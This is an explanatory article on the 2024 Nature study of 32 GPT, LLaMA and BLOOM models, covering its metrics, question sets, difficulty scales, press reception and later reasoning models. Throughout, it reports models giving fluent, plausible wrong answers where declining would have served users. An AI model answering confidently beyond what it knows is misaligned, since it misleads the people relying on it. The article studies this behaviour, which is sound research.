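# Do larger, instruction-tuned language models answer hard questions they should decline?

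## What it means for a model to avoid a question

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and generates more text to follow it. Millions of people use products of this kind, such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer questions in schoolwork, medicine, science and office work. The program can give a right answer, a wrong answer, or a non-answer such as "I don't know". Wrong answers usually read as fluently as right ones, so a user who cannot check them has good reason to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer.

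*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which developers train language models. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts itself until it predicts well what comes next. The result is a raw model, which many papers call a "base model". A raw model only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as on an exam sheet. To get an answer, a user arranges the text so that the answer is its natural continuation. In an example from *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025), a raw model given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" outputs 12, because both of the worked sums are one too high.

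Making a model larger usually means increasing three things together: its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program), its training data (counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words), and its compute (the amount of arithmetic that training takes). Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a study in *Nature*, list OpenAI's smallest GPT-3 model at 350 million parameters and its largest at 175 billion. OpenAI trained both on 300 billion tokens, but the large one took about 490 times as much compute. Meta trained its largest LLaMA-2 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens.

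The second stage turns a model that continues text into one that responds to requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on written instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a separate program learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers then train the model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Some developers also filter the model's output. Zhou and colleagues call all of this "shaping up", and a model that has gone through any of it a "shaped-up" model; "instruction-tuned" is the common near-synonym. For the largest model in the open BLOOM family, instruction tuning added less than 3% to the compute already used. Shaping up also builds developers' preferences into the model. People giving feedback have usually marked down replies that hedge, and at least one developer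 set out to build models that are never evasive.

The 2024 paper reports that as the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models grew and their developers tuned them to follow instructions, they answered more questions correctly. They also avoided far fewer questions, and sensible-looking wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. The models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, although avoidance would have been most useful there.

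### Three outcomes and several ways of not answering

Most tests of language models give no credit for either a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a school exam in which a student who does not know the answer does best to guess. The *Nature* study instead classifies responses as correct, incorrect or avoidant, and counts any response that does not answer the question as avoidant.

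SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions built by OpenAI researchers, uses nearly the same division. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the categories with the question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as "not attempted", and so does a reply that advises the user to look it up online.

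Zhou and colleagues took the idea of avoidance from psychology, where it includes procrastination, making excuses and changing the subject. They found three kinds in language models. Non-conforming avoidance is text that can't be read as an answer, such as a raw model drifting into an unrelated continuation. Epistemic avoidance is admitting ignorance or inability. Ethical avoidance is refusing a request because it seems harmful or improper. The word "abstention" is best kept for epistemic avoidance, such as "I don't know" or "I can't tell from this".

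These distinctions matter to the 2024 claim because raw models mostly avoided questions in the non-conforming way. When avoidance fell, most of what disappeared was failed text and only a little was candour, so it would be wrong to describe the early models as modest and the later ones as boastful. Still, useless text does protect users in one respect. Zhou and colleagues point out that early models failed so plainly at simple addition that nobody used them for it, whereas a plausible wrong sum gives users no such warning.

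*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on abstention, defines the term differently, as refusal to answer. This includes refusals on grounds of harm but excludes replies that ignore or reframe the question, which the survey treats as failures to follow instructions. Under this definition, much of what the raw models did in the *Nature* study would not be abstention.

Tests also differ in how they grade hedged answers. Under the SimpleQA rules, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect, because a contradiction counts even when it is hedged. The grading instructions in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the company Artificial Analysis, include an example in which a model is asked who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. It replies that it doesn't know,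 but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The answer is Ginet, but the reply gets "not attempted". The test also has a "partially correct" grade for replies such as "25" when the exact figure is 24.8. Under the grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), which uses the SimpleQA questions, replies too vague to make any factual claim count as "not attempted", along with admissions of ignorance and refusals. Small differences between two tests' avoidance figures may therefore come from the graders.

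### Hard questions and questions with no answer

A hard question has a correct answer that the model may fail to produce. For example, the *Nature* study includes the anagram "elmtweoascnednkg", whose solution is "acknowledgements". On the study's scale, people expected about 97 in 100 others to fail it. An unanswerable question has no correct answer for anyone, because it rests on a false premise, leaves out information that the answer depends on, or asks about a future that nobody knows. "Who won the men's World Cup in 2050?" is unanswerable today, however a model is trained. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, also says that some real questions have no available answer, whatever a model's size, reasoning or access to search.

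How hard a question is depends on who is answering it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time, though a child could see that there is one. They also asked it for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. The birthday has a definite answer, but it rarely appears in text and can't be worked out from the question. Declining would have been the better reply to both questions, but only because this model could not answer them correctly, and a better model should answer them.

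Wen and colleagues organize their survey around this difference, giving three grounds for abstaining: the question has no good answer, the model lacks the knowledge or confidence to give one, or answering would conflict with human values, for example by breaching someone's privacy. Making a model larger can fix only the lack of knowledge.

An admission of ignorance deserves full marks on an unanswerable question, but on a hard question that has an answer, it is better than an error and worse than the correct answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built from unanswerable questions, accepts "I don't know", "I can't say" and replies that point out what is wrong with the question, and it fails direct answers without caveats. The five sets of tasks in the *Nature* study (sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and transformations of text) all have answers. Every avoidant reply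 there is therefore also a missed answer, and the study's figures do not measure how the models treat unanswerable questions.

### The measures, with an invented example

The variables *c*, *a* and *i* are the percentages of questions with correct, avoidant and incorrect responses. They add up to 100, and five measures are calculated from them.

- The attempt rate is *c* + *i*, the share of all questions to which the model gives an answer, right or wrong.
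- The error rate per attempt is *i*/(*c* + *i*), the share of the answers given that are wrong.
- Prudence is *c* + *a*, the share of responses that are not wrong.
- The net score is *c* − *i*, so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns and an abstention counts as zero.
- The incorrect share of non-correct responses is *i*/(*a* + *i*): of the questions the model did not get right, how many it answered anyway.

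Prudence and the incorrect share come from Zhou and colleagues, who call the incorrect share "ultracrepidarianism", an old word for giving opinions beyond one's competence. Jackson and colleagues use the net score as their main metric.

The three models in the table below are invented, and each of them faces the same 100 answerable questions.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*c*) | 20 | 55 | 55 |
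| Avoidant (*a*) | 50 | 5 | 35 |
| Incorrect (*i*) | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Attempt rate | 50% | 95% | 65% |
| Error rate per attempt | 60% | 42.1% | 15.4% |
| Prudence | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Net score | −10 | +15 | +45 |
| Incorrect share of non-correct responses | 37.5% | 88.9% | 22.2% |

Suppose a developer replaces model X, which attempts 50 of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, with model Y, which attempts 95 and gets 40 wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 20% to 55%, and the error rate per attempt falls from 60% to 42%. But a user who asks all the questions now receives 10 more wrong answers. Y is therefore more reliable by error rate per attempt but less reliable by the total number of wrong answers.

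This has happened with real models. Wei and colleagues tested Haiku and Opus, the smallest and largest of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, on SimpleQA. Opus answered 23.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 5.1% for Haiku. Opus was also wrong in a smaller share of its attempts, about 61% compared with 79%, but it gave wrong answers to 36.9% of all questions, compared with 19.6% for Haiku.

Model Z gets as many questions right as Y, but it abstains on 30 of the 40 questions that Y got wrong. A more accurate model therefore doesn't have to give more wrong answers. The invented numbers favor Z in one way, because it abstains more without losing any correct answers. Wen and colleagues report several experiments in which training a model to abstain also made it decline questions it should have answered, so in practice Z would probably lose some of its 55 correct answers.

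The incorrect share needs the most careful reading because its denominator includes only the questions that the model does not get right. That set shrinks as the model improves, so the share can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1-mini answered 63.4% of the questions incorrectly and avoided 28.5%, while the stronger o1-preview answered 48.1% incorrectly and avoided 9.2%. The incorrect share rose from 69% to 84%, which on its own makes o1-preview look worse. But wrong answers fell by 15 percentage points, the error rate per attempt fell from about 89% to 53%, and o1-preview answered many more questions correctly.

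The share is useful because it measures how often a model answers when it has no right answer to give. But each model's share is based only on the questions that model missed, and a strong model is likely to miss the most obscure or awkward ones. Comparisons are therefore safest between models of similar accuracy, such as Y and Z.

No measure is immune to a model that never answers. Such a model has perfect prudence, no wrong answers and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues note that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested, though all 36 attempted at least 42% of the questions. A model that answers everything and gets half of it wrong also has a net score of zero. The size of the penalty for a wrong answer is a choice, and it determines how sure a model must be for answering to raise its expected score. Jackson and colleagues subtract one point for an error, whereas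 Wei and colleagues mention nine as a possible penalty, at which a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempts are right.

The names of these measures vary from paper to paper. The survey by Wen and colleagues uses "coverage" for the attempt rate and "effective reliability" for the net score. It also lists a "prudence score", which measures how often a model abstains when it should and differs from prudence in the *Nature* study. Jackson and colleagues define the "hallucination rate" as the incorrect share, with partially correct answers added to the denominator. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the same phrase for answering a question on which the model should have abstained. It also counts correct abstentions toward "accuracy", so a model could reach 100% accuracy on a set of unanswerable questions by abstaining every time.

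## The 2024 Nature study of 32 models

A few generations after language models failed at 20 + 183, some could add 50-digit numbers, and people began to use them as calculators, for example to convert measurements. But a model would fail at "Add 3913 and 92", and might get the sum right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =" instead. Zhou and colleagues use this example to explain reliability. They call a model reliable if its errors follow a pattern that people can understand and adjust to, so a model can become more accurate and less reliable at the same time.

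José Hernández-Orallo led the project, and his co-authors were Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert, Cèsar Ferri, Yael Moros-Daval and Fernando Martínez-Plumed. They worked in Valencia and Cambridge. They examined whether models make errors on the questions people find difficult, how often models give a wrong answer instead of avoiding the question, and how much the outcome depends on the wording of the question.

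### Models, questions and wordings

The 32 models came out between 2020 and 2023. Seventeen are raw and fifteen are shaped up, and the shaping varied a good deal between developers.

| Family and developer | Raw models | Shaped-up models | What the shaping consisted of |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | GPT-3 ada, babbage, curie, davinci | text-davinci-001, 002 and 003; GPT-3.5-turbo; two versions of GPT-4 | Training on human-written examples, then on human feedback; from GPT-3.5-turbo on, also safety training and an output filter |
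| LLaMA (Meta) | LLaMA in four sizes, 7 to 65 billion parameters; LLaMA-2 in three, 7 to 70 billion | LLaMA-2-chat in the same three sizes as LLaMA-2 | Human feedback and safety training |
| BLOOM (BigScience, an open research collaboration) | Six sizes, 560 million to 176 billion parameters | BLOOMz in the same six sizes | Further training on many tasks at once, without human feedback or safety training |

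Every model faced the same five sets of questions.

| Set | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3,142 | Sums of two numbers of 1 to 100 digits each |
| Anagram | 1,570 | Scrambled English words of 3 to 20 letters |
| Locality | 2,341 | The most populous city within a given distance of a named city |
| Science | 1,544 | Multiple-choice questions: 1,000 on basic science, 544 at graduate level |
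| Transforms | 730 | Rearranging or extracting information, in 73 tasks of 10 items each |

For the sums, the researchers generated 5,000 random pairs of numbers and discarded those where both numbers were long, such as two 60-digit numbers, because too many sums would otherwise have been at the hard end of the scale. A 100-digit number plus a 30-digit one could stay. For the city questions, they used only places with a one-word name that no other city shares, which makes answers easier to check. The science questions come from the existing tests OpenBookQA and GPQA. The transformations imitate office work. In one, the model must cut 15 minutes from each keynote in a conference programme and move everything else forward. In another, it must list a patient's prescribed drugs alphabetically from a record that also names several drugs he can't take.

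The researchers put each question to each model in 15 wordings, which they took or adapted from textbooks, exams, scientific papers and websites. Some are commands, such as "Make the addition of 24427 and 7120." Others are unfinished statements, such as "The sum of 47309068053 and 95464 is". The difference matters for raw models, which only continue text. A number is the natural continuation of the unfinished statement, whereas the command could equally be the first line of a worksheet.

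The researchers set the "temperature" to zero, so a model picks the most probable next token at each step instead of choosing randomly among likely ones. Differences among the 15 responses to one question therefore come almost entirely from the wording of the prompt. They also used no system prompt, the instructions a company usually places before the user's text. A chat product with its own instructions and some randomness could behave differently from the same model in this experiment.

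The study produced about 4.2 million responses, too many for people to grade. The researchers wrote rules that sort each response into correct, avoidant or incorrect by looking for patterns in its text. The rules have to handle a bare number, a number at the end of a long explanation, and a page of text that never addresses the question. Zhou and colleagues report that the rules were very accurate. The line between "avoidant" and "incorrect" is probably hardest to draw for raw models, whose output rambles most. Anyone can check the grading, because the researchers published the questions, prompts, responses and scores. They encrypted the archive and supplied the access code, to keep automated web scrapers from adding the questions to later models' training data.

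Two surveys of people supplied the scale of human-perceived difficulty and a test of whether readers notice wrong answers.

### Separating size from tuning

The effects of size and tuning are hard to separate in the GPT family. Text-davinci-003 has 500 times as many parameters as GPT-3 ada, and OpenAI also trained it on human feedback. Comparing it with the raw davinci comes closer to isolating the effect of tuning, since both have 175 billion parameters, but OpenAI has not disclosed the data or compute used for text-davinci-003. For GPT-4, it has not disclosed the data, compute or size.

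BLOOM and LLaMA-2 allow a cleaner comparison because their developers released six BLOOM models and three LLaMA-2 models in both raw and shaped-up forms. Both forms of a model had the same pretraining, so if BLOOM-3b avoids more questions than BLOOMz-3b, the tuning accounts for the difference. If BLOOM-560m avoids more than BLOOM-176b, size accounts for the difference, since neither was tuned. Comparing BLOOMz-560m with BLOOMz-176b shows whether size still matters after instruction tuning.

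The larger and smaller models in these pairs differ much more in parameters and compute than in training data. The BLOOM models were all pretrained on between 350 and 366 billion tokens, while compute rose about 315-fold from the smallest to the largest. All three LLaMA-2 sizes were pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, while compute rose about tenfold. So we can't tell from these pairs what happens when a developer trains a model of fixed size on much more text.

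The match within each pair is also slightly imperfect. The researchers ran the largest raw BLOOM model through an online service, but ran its BLOOMz counterpart on their own machines, storing its parameters at lower precision so that it would fit. They also ran the raw LLaMA-2 models on a commercial service and the chat versions in-house. These differences might change some answers, but they are unlikely to explain the wide gap the study found between raw and shaped-up models.

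### How avoidance changed

In the GPT family, avoidance fell steeply from GPT-3 ada to text-davinci-003, and wrong answers increasingly replaced it. Avoidance rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared with GPT-4. Correct answers became more common as the models grew and were tuned. LLaMA changed less, although its earliest and latest models still differ clearly, and BLOOM changed in the same direction.

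Zhou and colleagues then plotted avoidance and wrong answers against training compute for the 26 of 32 models whose compute is known, which excludes the six shaped-up OpenAI models. Shaped-up models avoided far fewer questions than raw ones and gave many more wrong answers. Wrong answers increased considerably with compute among the raw models and did not decrease among the shaped-up ones.

The percentages of correct, wrong and avoidant answers add up to 100. For raw models, correct and wrong answers both increased with size, so avoidance must have fallen by the sum of the two increases. For shaped-up models, correct answers increased with size while wrong answers held steady or rose, so the whole gain in correct answers came from less avoidance rather than fewer wrong answers.

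The same arithmetic affects what Zhou and colleagues call ultracrepidarianism, which is wrong answers as a share of all non-correct responses. This share increased strongly with scale, and they interpret the increase as models more and more often answering when they do not know. Part of the increase is automatic, because the share rises whenever a model gets more questions right without giving fewer wrong answers. Among raw models, the increase also reflects a rise in the number of wrong answers.

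The only shaped-up models in the scaling plot are six BLOOMz models and three LLaMA-2-chat models, and neither family was at the front of the field. Avoidance nearly disappeared in GPT-4, which fits the trend in the open models. But OpenAI changed the size, data and tuning together from one product to the next, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop came from size.

Training a model to respond to instructions seems to be enough to remove much of its avoidance, even without human raters who mark down "I don't know". Six of the nine shaped-up models in the plot are BLOOMz models, which BigScience made by further training on a mixture of tasks, without human feedback. Raters' dislike of hedging, which Zhou and colleagues mention, is a natural explanation for the drop in avoidance, but it would not apply to these six models.

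Zhou and colleagues summarize each model with six indicators. Three measure correct answers: their proportion, their stability across wordings, and how closely they follow human-perceived difficulty. The other three apply the same measures to prudence, the share of responses that are not wrong. The shaped-up models gave more correct answers than the raw ones but were less prudent. The largest shaped-up model in each family (the second version of GPT-4, LLaMA-2-70b-chat and BLOOMz-176b) gave the most correct answers and was the most stable, but was no better than other models on the remaining indicators, and sometimes worse.

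None of the six is the error rate per attempt, which matters for interpreting the word "reliable" in the paper's title. Prudence can fall while that error rate also falls, as with models X and Y above, so a drop in prudence doesn't by itself make any single answer less trustworthy.

### How much depends on the wording

The stability indicator averages two probabilities. The first is the probability that, given a randomly chosen correct response, the model is also correct under a random one of the 15 wordings of the same question. The second is the probability that, given a randomly chosen response that is not correct, the model is also not correct under a random wording. The average always lies between 0.5 and 1, and the researchers rescale it to 0 to 100.

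Let *q* be the share of the 15 wordings under which a model gets a particular question right, *m* the mean of *q* over all questions, and *v* its variance. The two probabilities are *m* + *v*/*m* and (1 − *m*) + *v*/(1 − *m*), so their average is 1/2 + *v*/(2*m*(1 − *m*)). On the stretched scale this becomes 100 × *v*/(*m*(1 − *m*)). A model that gets each question right under all wordings or under none scores 100. A model that gets every question right under the same share of wordings scores 0, because whether it answers correctly then depends on the wording and not on the question. The second version of the indicator replaces "correct" with "not wrong".

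Shaped-up models scored higher on both versions. The raw GPT-3 models and all the LLaMA models without chat tuning were very sensitive to wording, even for additions, where the request is clear. GPT-3 davinci and the raw LLaMA models could answer some easy questions only with carefully chosen prompts. The shaped-up models' performance still varied with wording in some areas at all levels of difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard questions produced more errors on easy ones, so a user who adopts a wording because it solved a hard problem may get worse answers to simple requests.

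### How much of the lost avoidance was caution

Much of the press coverage described the result as models becoming less willing to admit ignorance. Euronews (2024) reported that earlier models would say they could not find an answer or needed more information. OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* reprinted the opening of *Nature*'s own news story, which contrasts giving wrong answers with admitting ignorance. Engadget's headline, *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*, makes the same claim. This description is mostly mistaken for the raw models, whose avoidance consisted largely of non-answers rather than admissions of ignorance.

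This is also the most serious objection to reading the fall in avoidance as a rise in overconfidence. Suppose a raw model responds to the command about 24427 and 7120 with three more exercises, and the study's rules count this as avoidance. After tuning, the model treats the text as a request and outputs a number, which the rules count as an error if it is wrong. The model's grasp of addition may be no better or worse than before, and its sense of its own limits, if it has one, may not have changed either.

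Each science question has four options, so a model that picks a letter at random is right about a quarter of the time. Suppose a raw model drifts off topic on 400 science questions it can't solve. Tuning that only made it choose a letter would produce about 100 more correct answers and 300 more wrong ones. Correct and wrong answers would both rise and avoidance would collapse, as in the study, even though the model would have learned no science and become no less cautious.

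Zhou and colleagues anticipated part of this. They sorted the avoidant responses by type and found that admissions of ignorance or inability replaced some of the irrelevant text in shaped-up models, which they consider an improvement. But this change was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. On their account, tuning taught models to respond to questions much faster than it taught them to decline those they could not answer. The cause also makes little difference to users, because either way they lose the warning that irrelevant text gives.

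Their reply is convincing about what users experience but less so about what tuning did to the models. Comparisons that start from a raw model mix two changes, only one of which involves caution. Comparisons among models that already follow instructions are more informative. GPT-4 avoided less than GPT-3.5-turbo, although OpenAI had trained both on human feedback and both could output "I don't know". Among the nine open shaped-up models, the larger ones gave more correct answers but not fewer wrong ones. Learning to follow instructions doesn't explain these results as easily. They support a narrower claim than the one in the headlines, that as shaped-up models improved, they did not become better at declining the questions they still got wrong.

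The small rise in avoidance at GPT-3.5-turbo more likely reflects choices the developer made between versions than refusals on ethical grounds. Zhou and colleagues report that avoidance varied with the version of the model. The rise coincides with OpenAI's introduction of safety training and an output filter, so some of it could be ethical refusals. But that seems unlikely for sums, anagrams and questions about cities, and GPT-4 avoided much less with the same kind of safety measures.

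### No offer to abstain

A second weakness is in the prompts. The models had no system prompt, so they had no general instruction about what to do when unsure, and none of the sample prompts in the paper gives them the option to decline. The transformation prompts tell the model to output only the requested result, without explanation, which rules out a sentence such as "I can't tell from this record". One of the science prompts tells the model that it must provide the correct option from the list. A model well trained to follow instructions would have to disobey these prompts to decline.

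The study did not run the same questions with and without permission to abstain, so it can't separate what models can do from what they do by default. This matters less for the study's own purpose, because the researchers wanted prompts that resemble ordinary requests, and people who ask for a sum rarely add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Permission also doesn't always help. DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Kalai's birthday even though the prompt told it to respond only if it knew.

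So the results describe how the models behaved by default in 2023, with the default wording. They are weak evidence that the models could not have abstained if asked.

### Which questions, and whose answers

The averages also depend on the choice of questions. The study gives its five sets equal weight, so the 730 transformations count for as much as the 3,142 additions. Many questions are very hard for the general public. On the study's difficulty scale, more than 90% of people would be expected to fail each of the paper's three sample city questions. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation, since most of the people who helped set the scale were not experts. They also had no data on how often people use each kind of prompt. The share of wrong answers is therefore not an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads its users. The comparison between models is more reliable, because every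 model was given the same questions in the same wordings.

Errors in the answer key can also make models look unreliable. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that wrong labels are common in popular tests and can distort measured failure rates. They revised questions from fifteen existing tests to remove mislabelled and ambiguous items, then ran a wide range of models on the cleaned versions. Even the leading models of early 2025 failed on simple tasks such as primary-school word problems. This independently supports the *Nature* study's finding that errors persist on easy questions, and makes it unlikely that bad labels fully explain that finding.

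### Reception

*Nature* does not appear to have published a formal reply to the study. In the press, outside commentators mostly criticized the models rather than the study's method. Futurism quoted Mike Hicks, a philosopher of science and technology at the University of Glasgow who was not involved in the study. He had told *Nature* that the models' behaviour looked to him like what philosophers would call bullshitting, and that they were getting better at pretending to be knowledgeable. His description fits a shaped-up model that produces fluent wrong answers, but a model can produce those without pretence if its training rewards answering, so his remark is more a judgment of the finding than further evidence for it.

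In IBM's *Large(r) language models*, company inventor Bishwaranjan Bhattacharjee suggested that users ask whether they can check a model's output quickly, whatever the model's size. The answer depends partly on the task. An anagram takes a moment to check, however hard it was to solve, while a claim about an obscure city may take longer to verify than to look up. The article also quotes Lexin Zhou as saying that errors had "gone up substantially" because newer models rarely avoid questions beyond their competence. This fairly summarizes the comparison between raw and shaped-up models, though a reader could take it to mean that each answer had become less likely to be right.

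The researchers' university, Universitat Politècnica de València, was less careful in places. Its website called the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 alarming, but only for certain aspects of reliability (Universitat Politècnica de València, 2024). The headline of its press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, omits that limit. In the release, Wout Schellaert concluded that the models were becoming "increasingly unreliable from a human point of view". That statement is defensible under the paper's own definition of reliability. Without the definition, it sounds as if GPT-4 got more things wrong than GPT-3 because it knew less, but the study found that GPT-4 could answer more questions correctly.

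Zhou and colleagues suggest that the result may follow from what developers were aiming for, and do not present it as a law of scaling. A model scores higher on tests by getting more questions right, including hard ones, and it looks diligent if it always produces something meaningful. They propose that developers add two penalties to the training objective, one when errors don't follow human-perceived difficulty and one when people would mistake a wrong answer for a right one. They want developers to look for the right amount of avoidance instead of trying to eliminate it. They also suggest that models for medicine and other critical fields could have an explicit option to reject a question, or a second AI system that checks the output.

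Engadget doubted that companies would take this up, because a chatbot that often says it doesn't know would seem less advanced and bring in less money. That prediction is reasonable, but it needs to be checked against what companies released afterwards.

### Systems the study left out

When the paper appeared in September 2024, its newest models were more than a year old. Engadget pointed out that it did not include GPT-4o or o1-preview. Zhou and colleagues also excluded systems that use external tools or elaborate reasoning techniques, and acknowledged that such systems might behave differently. This exclusion matters for several of the five sets. For example, a model with tools could use a calculator program for the 60-digit sums and look up a map for the city questions.

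Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published a separate collection of examples from four newer models: o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". In others, the two o1 models worked on a hard question for between 50 and more than 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

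The researchers rightly call the examples anecdotal. They drew the hard questions from the most difficult 1% of their sets, where almost any model will fail, and did not report how often each model declined or succeeded. The conditions also differ from the main study's, because the researchers used the companies' own chat interfaces for every model except Llama. The examples show that these models sometimes give a wrong answer where they should have declined, but not that they do so as often as GPT-4 did. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release nevertheless presented the persistence of these problems in o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a finding.

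The SimpleQA figures for the two o1 models, given above, are more mixed. Both reasoning models still avoided some questions, though the stronger one avoided fewer, which is consistent with the *Nature* study.

Research on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and often use tools, covers some of what the 2024 study left out. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that larger models and reasoning models were on average more reliable than smaller ones, although reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. Its measures differ from those of Zhou and colleagues and include how consistently an agent behaves and how well its confidence predicts its success. Gains on the second measure were weak, and reasoning models were not significantly more predictable on GAIA, a test of general AI assistants. In one restricted setup, most models gained no more accuracy by withholding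 the answers they were least confident about than by withholding answers at random.

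## Do errors follow what people find difficult?

In the *Nature* study, the share of correct answers fell for all the models as human-perceived difficulty rose, and the correlations were high everywhere except for the BLOOM models on addition. Some accounts of the study could suggest that models' errors have little to do with human difficulty. IBM wrote in its article on the study that what a person finds difficult is not necessarily what a language model finds difficult. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, summarized the study for Science Media Centre Spain as showing that larger models do better on difficult tasks but become less reliable on simple ones.

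Zhou and colleagues were worried about two other results. Models still made errors on the easiest questions, and they did not avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. In the press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, José Hernández-Orallo loosely describes a mismatch between the tasks people expect models to fail and the tasks models do fail. In the same release, Yael Moros-Daval correctly says that models tend to be less accurate on tasks people consider difficult, but are not fully accurate even on simple ones.

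### How the study measured difficulty

The study has 9,327 questions. People had already rated the difficulty of the science questions. For each of the other tasks, the researchers estimated difficulty from a feature of the question that a computer can calculate. To choose these features, they ran a survey, S1, that recorded how hard the questions seemed to participants recruited through Prolific and how well those participants answered them. The researchers then compared several candidate features for each task and kept the one that best matched participants' expectations.

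| Task | Measure of difficulty | Easiest and hardest published examples (score out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of carries | 24427 + 7120 (35); a 22-digit number plus a 20-digit one (99) |
| Anagram | Number of letters | "efe" (18); "elmtweoascnednkg" (97) |
| Locality | How little known the named city is | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92); within 39 km of Akil (99.9) |
| Science | Human ratings, blended from two sources | Shining a light through a diamond (37); missing reagents in a chemical reaction (99.97) |
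| Transforms | Word counts combined with edit distance | Extracting the domain from an email address (39); listing a patient's drugs (65) |

A carry occurs when a column of digits adds up to 10 or more and a 1 moves into the next column. The study measures edit distance with the Levenshtein version, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Here it approximates how much text the model has to change.

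Carries, letters and word counts have different units. The researchers converted each to a common scale from 0 to 100 by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the survey answers. A score of 35 means that participants expected about 35 in 100 people to fail. The published sums are enough to recover the curve for addition. A sum with *k* carries scores about

100 / (1 + e^(1.22 − 0.61*k*)),

which gives 35 for one carry, 65 for three and 99 for nine. The same curve gives 23 for a sum with no carries at all, such as 20 + 33. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of adults would get that wrong, so the scale works better as a ranking of questions than as a forecast of human failure. Zhou and colleagues themselves advise caution over small differences.

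The choice of feature also affects what counts as easy. Adding 2 to a 90-digit number usually involves no carry, so it gets a difficulty score of only 23, even though the model has to reproduce 90 digits. Sums like this stayed in the set, so some of the errors on "easy" additions may be copying errors.

A different problem with the city questions is that few of them may be easy for most people. Even the question about Toronto, a famous city, has a difficulty score of 92. For the analysis, the researchers sorted each set by difficulty into 30 equal bins, with about 78 questions per bin for cities and about 24 for transformations. The first bin therefore holds the easiest questions in the set, even if those questions are hard.

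### What changed with difficulty and what did not

The models made errors even on the easiest questions, except for GPT-4 on science, where its results were almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% of the questions right at the lowest difficulty level of any task, after a correction for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions. The GPT models' errors on easy questions were most obvious in anagrams, city questions and transformations. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

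How often the models avoided answering barely followed difficulty. A model that gets only 10% of hard questions right would avoid most of them if it could tell which were beyond it. Zhou and colleagues found only scattered, weak correlations between difficulty and avoidance, in the last three GPT models on anagrams, cities and science, and in a few LLaMA models on anagrams and science. In some other cases, avoidance rose at first and then levelled off while the questions kept getting harder. As difficulty increased, avoidance rarely rose faster than wrong answers did. Users therefore couldn't count on the models to answer easy questions correctly or to decline hard ones.

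The researchers suggest that developers' choice of training data could explain why progress came on hard questions. Larger collections of text contain more difficult examples, and developers may give extra weight to authoritative sources, which tend to be sophisticated, reducing the influence of simple material. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the study's matched pairs of models can't show whether it is right because they differ little in their training data.

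### Concordance and correlation

A model can make many errors on easy questions even when its errors correlate strongly with difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a measure called difficulty concordance, which scores how close a model comes to passing every question up to some difficulty and failing every question beyond it. The table uses two invented models to illustrate the difference between correlation and concordance, giving the percentage of questions each model gets right at ten levels of difficulty.

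| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 95 | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Model Q | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models get half of the questions right overall. Model P's accuracy has a perfect rank correlation with difficulty, −1, because it drops at every level. Model Q's correlation is only −0.87, because its accuracy is the same across the first five levels and again across the last five. But Q has perfect concordance, unlike P, and is much more useful to someone who knows its limit. They can give Q every question up to level 5 and never get a wrong answer, whereas P gets a quarter of those questions wrong.

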